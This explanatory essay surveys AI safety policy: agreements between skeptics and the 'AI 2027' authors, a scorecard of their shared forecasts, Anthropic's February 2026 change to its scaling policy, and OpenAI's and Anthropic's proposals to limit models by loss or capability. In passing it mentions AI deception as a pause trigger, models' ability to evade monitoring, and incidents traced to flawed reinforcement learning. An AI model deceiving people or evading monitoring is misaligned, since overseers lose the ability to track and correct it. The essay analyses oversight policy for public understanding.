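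Its central agreement is that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal. The paper defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the most capable people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

Someone who rejects the "if" in a conditional can agree to it without giving anything up. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that in such a world their own view would have failed or stopped being useful. They repeat an earlier admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. These are real commitments, like the answers Narayanan gave Cotra.

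However, much of the conditional is true by definition. If AI can learn any new job better than the best people can, displaced workers can't move to other jobs. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build such a system in a laboratory, because Narayanan and Kapoor believe in the speed limit that Narayanan described to Cotra. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived gradually over a longer period.

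The five authors support several policies whichever side is right. Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine systems during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need legal protection. Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing. Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons. The authors also agree that rapid AI progress in secret could be catastrophic, so information about capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

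They agreed on these policies without agreeing about the danger. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The "AI 2027" authors also think that most ways of controlling AI will fail once it is far more capable than people, so they consider it essential to align AI with human values. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in controls other than alignment. The article is a success for campaigners who want an audit law, though not for those who want to make skeptics fear extinction. The public also seems able to separate policy from predictions of danger, since the Engagious focus groups supported safeguards whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

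### The shared forecasts a year later

The authors also made forecasts together, some of which are already in trouble:

| Shared view in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work on its own for long periods | Doubtful |
| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | Doubtful |
| Most existing benchmarks will saturate within a few years | On course |
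| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Open |
| In early 2029, AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Wrong already, if mathematics counts |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but no longer a shared view |

A benchmark is saturated when AI matches or beats experts on it. The authors thought this could happen by 2027 or 2028 to every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their examples include RE-Bench, on which AI has passed human experts, and ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with one choice of software. An article on the Chinese site 53AI gives another example, CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research. AI's success rate was about 20 percent in 2024, and AI had saturated the test fifteen months later. Narayanan and Kapoor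 had said in advance that such scores would not mean AI could replace people in the corresponding jobs, so this success isn't evidence against their view.

The forecast about science has been the least accurate. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, more than two years before the date in the forecast. A defender could say that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problem, but most readers in 2025 would probably have taken the forecast to rule out such a result.

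The first two views in the table included no numbers, so people can argue about them indefinitely. OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face for four and a half days, which seems long for software described as "mostly" a tool. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, which could reasonably count as dramatic, but the low end of its range is a modest 1.3 times.

The forecast about flights is almost impossible to prove wrong, because the authors wrote only that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a trip to Paris by the end of 2029. Agents such as Dots now make purchases, but their error rates are still unknown.

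Kokotajlo has since abandoned the last forecast and now thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not. His change of view doesn't undo the agreement on policy, which the authors said should hold on any timeline, but it shows that forecasts shared by opponents can turn out wrong, or stop being shared, within a year.

### Who says the trigger has been met?

Under a voluntary commitment, the company that would have to pay for the safeguard usually decides whether its model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky thought that success would eventually depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. The 2024 treaty proposal would leave the decision to government AI safety institutes. A reader commenting on a copy of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* objected that this put off the crucial details. That is true, but legislators often set a standard and leave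 an agency to apply it, as they do with drug safety.

An outside judge also needs to see the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a February 2026 report by Anthropic. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, but notes that the report relies substantially on evidence that isn't public. Readers therefore have to trust both METR and Anthropic, which is better than trusting Anthropic alone.

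Even with full access, the answer may be unclear. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests can't show that the risk is high. The results of a long laboratory trial the company supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, which a worried person will approve of but a skeptic could call the false alarm they feared.

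Some people think the triggers have already been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what a careful person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deception. It argues that AI has since met such conditions, so companies should pause. This is a useful way to check whether people have become used to behavior that would once have alarmed them. But anyone who chooses a trigger after seeing the results can choose one that has been met, so a retroactive commitment can't replace one that people made in advance.

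### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and says it achieved a good deal. To comply, the company built better software to block dangerous requests about weapons, and in May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first one. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

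The original policy also implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave three main reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. To support the last reason, it cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

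Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, also discuss Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Doing so could force the company to accept expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any if-then rule creates this incentive if the company judges its own models.

Anthropic's old policy also required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The February version removed that threshold and kept a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR's later estimate of the speedup at Anthropic ranges from below that threshold to above it. The comparison is rough, because METR may have used a different baseline and Anthropic revised the policy three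 more times by the end of May. Still, it suggests that the higher threshold could be as ambiguous as the old ones.

This looks like moving the goalposts, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. In its defense, Anthropic explained the change publicly and kept its existing safeguards. The old policy also already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund were unhappy at first but came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They like the new risk reports, due every three to six months, and the published list of safety goals. But the goals aren't binding, outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will largely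 be "grading its own homework".

Karnofsky, who led the revision, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this needed only the prospect of embarrassment, not an ironclad promise. A commenter on that piece thought his position had changed since his 2024 paper. In that paper, he did warn that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large profits, and he discussed escape clauses. But he also included delay in his definition of an if-then commitment, so a reader could fairly have expected more than embarrassment.

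The change matters most to people who are worried about AI, because those who stopped asking for safeguards now in return for a promise of safeguards later may get neither. Skeptics who accepted the rule because they thought it would probably never apply have lost little. A law would be a better basis for the deal because the company couldn't rewrite it alone.

### Preparations that could do harm

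Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection, which better tests and stricter laws would not fully answer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their main example is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation could concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on systems that could all fail at once.

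They prefer resilience, the ability to notice and recover from harms that nobody foresaw. Some evidence supports this preference. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI manipulation of elections, which many people thought was imminent, had not happened by September 2025, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers. If-then rules based on expert predictions might have covered election manipulation but missed the harm from chatbots.

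Karnofsky's framework raises the issue of nonproliferation. If a model crosses the weapons tripwire, a rule might forbid its developer from publishing the weights, since anyone could then remove the safeguards. He admits that open models have especially large benefits and leaves the question unresolved. The joint article holds that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks.

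A trigger narrows this disagreement by limiting the restriction to models that have shown a dangerous ability. Narayanan told Cotra that compelling evidence of AI-assisted smallpox might justify some kind of pause. He might prefer triggers based on harm that has already occurred. The newsletter Transformer describes a proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy that would match responses to demonstrated harms as well as to capabilities. Harm is easier to verify than a hidden ability, but a trigger based on harm would come too late for a pandemic or another irreversible disaster.

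### A limit without a number

The newest proposal of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

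That is too dismissive, because OpenAI did suggest a way to measure progress. Stanciuc (2026) reported a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

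Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Kokotajlo thanking Pachocki for it. Both camps asked for this sort of disclosure in their joint article.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but finds three drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

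The first is that the measure covers only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

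Companies could also easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on the first stage of training would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

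Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would make cheating harder, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when the measures conflict. Overall capability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so nobody knows whether a rise from 127 to 137 is as large as one from 137 to 147. A limit can work without equal steps, but it needs a measure that correctly ranks models by how dangerous they are.

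A skeptic has a further reason to prefer Kaplan's additions. Loss can keep falling even if AI never becomes dangerous, so a fixed limit on loss could slow an ordinary technology without any safety benefit. The ability to evade monitoring is much more closely tied to the danger, and someone who thinks AI will never acquire that ability can accept a limit on it, expecting it to restrict little. OpenAI's proposal goes partway toward such a limit, since Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.
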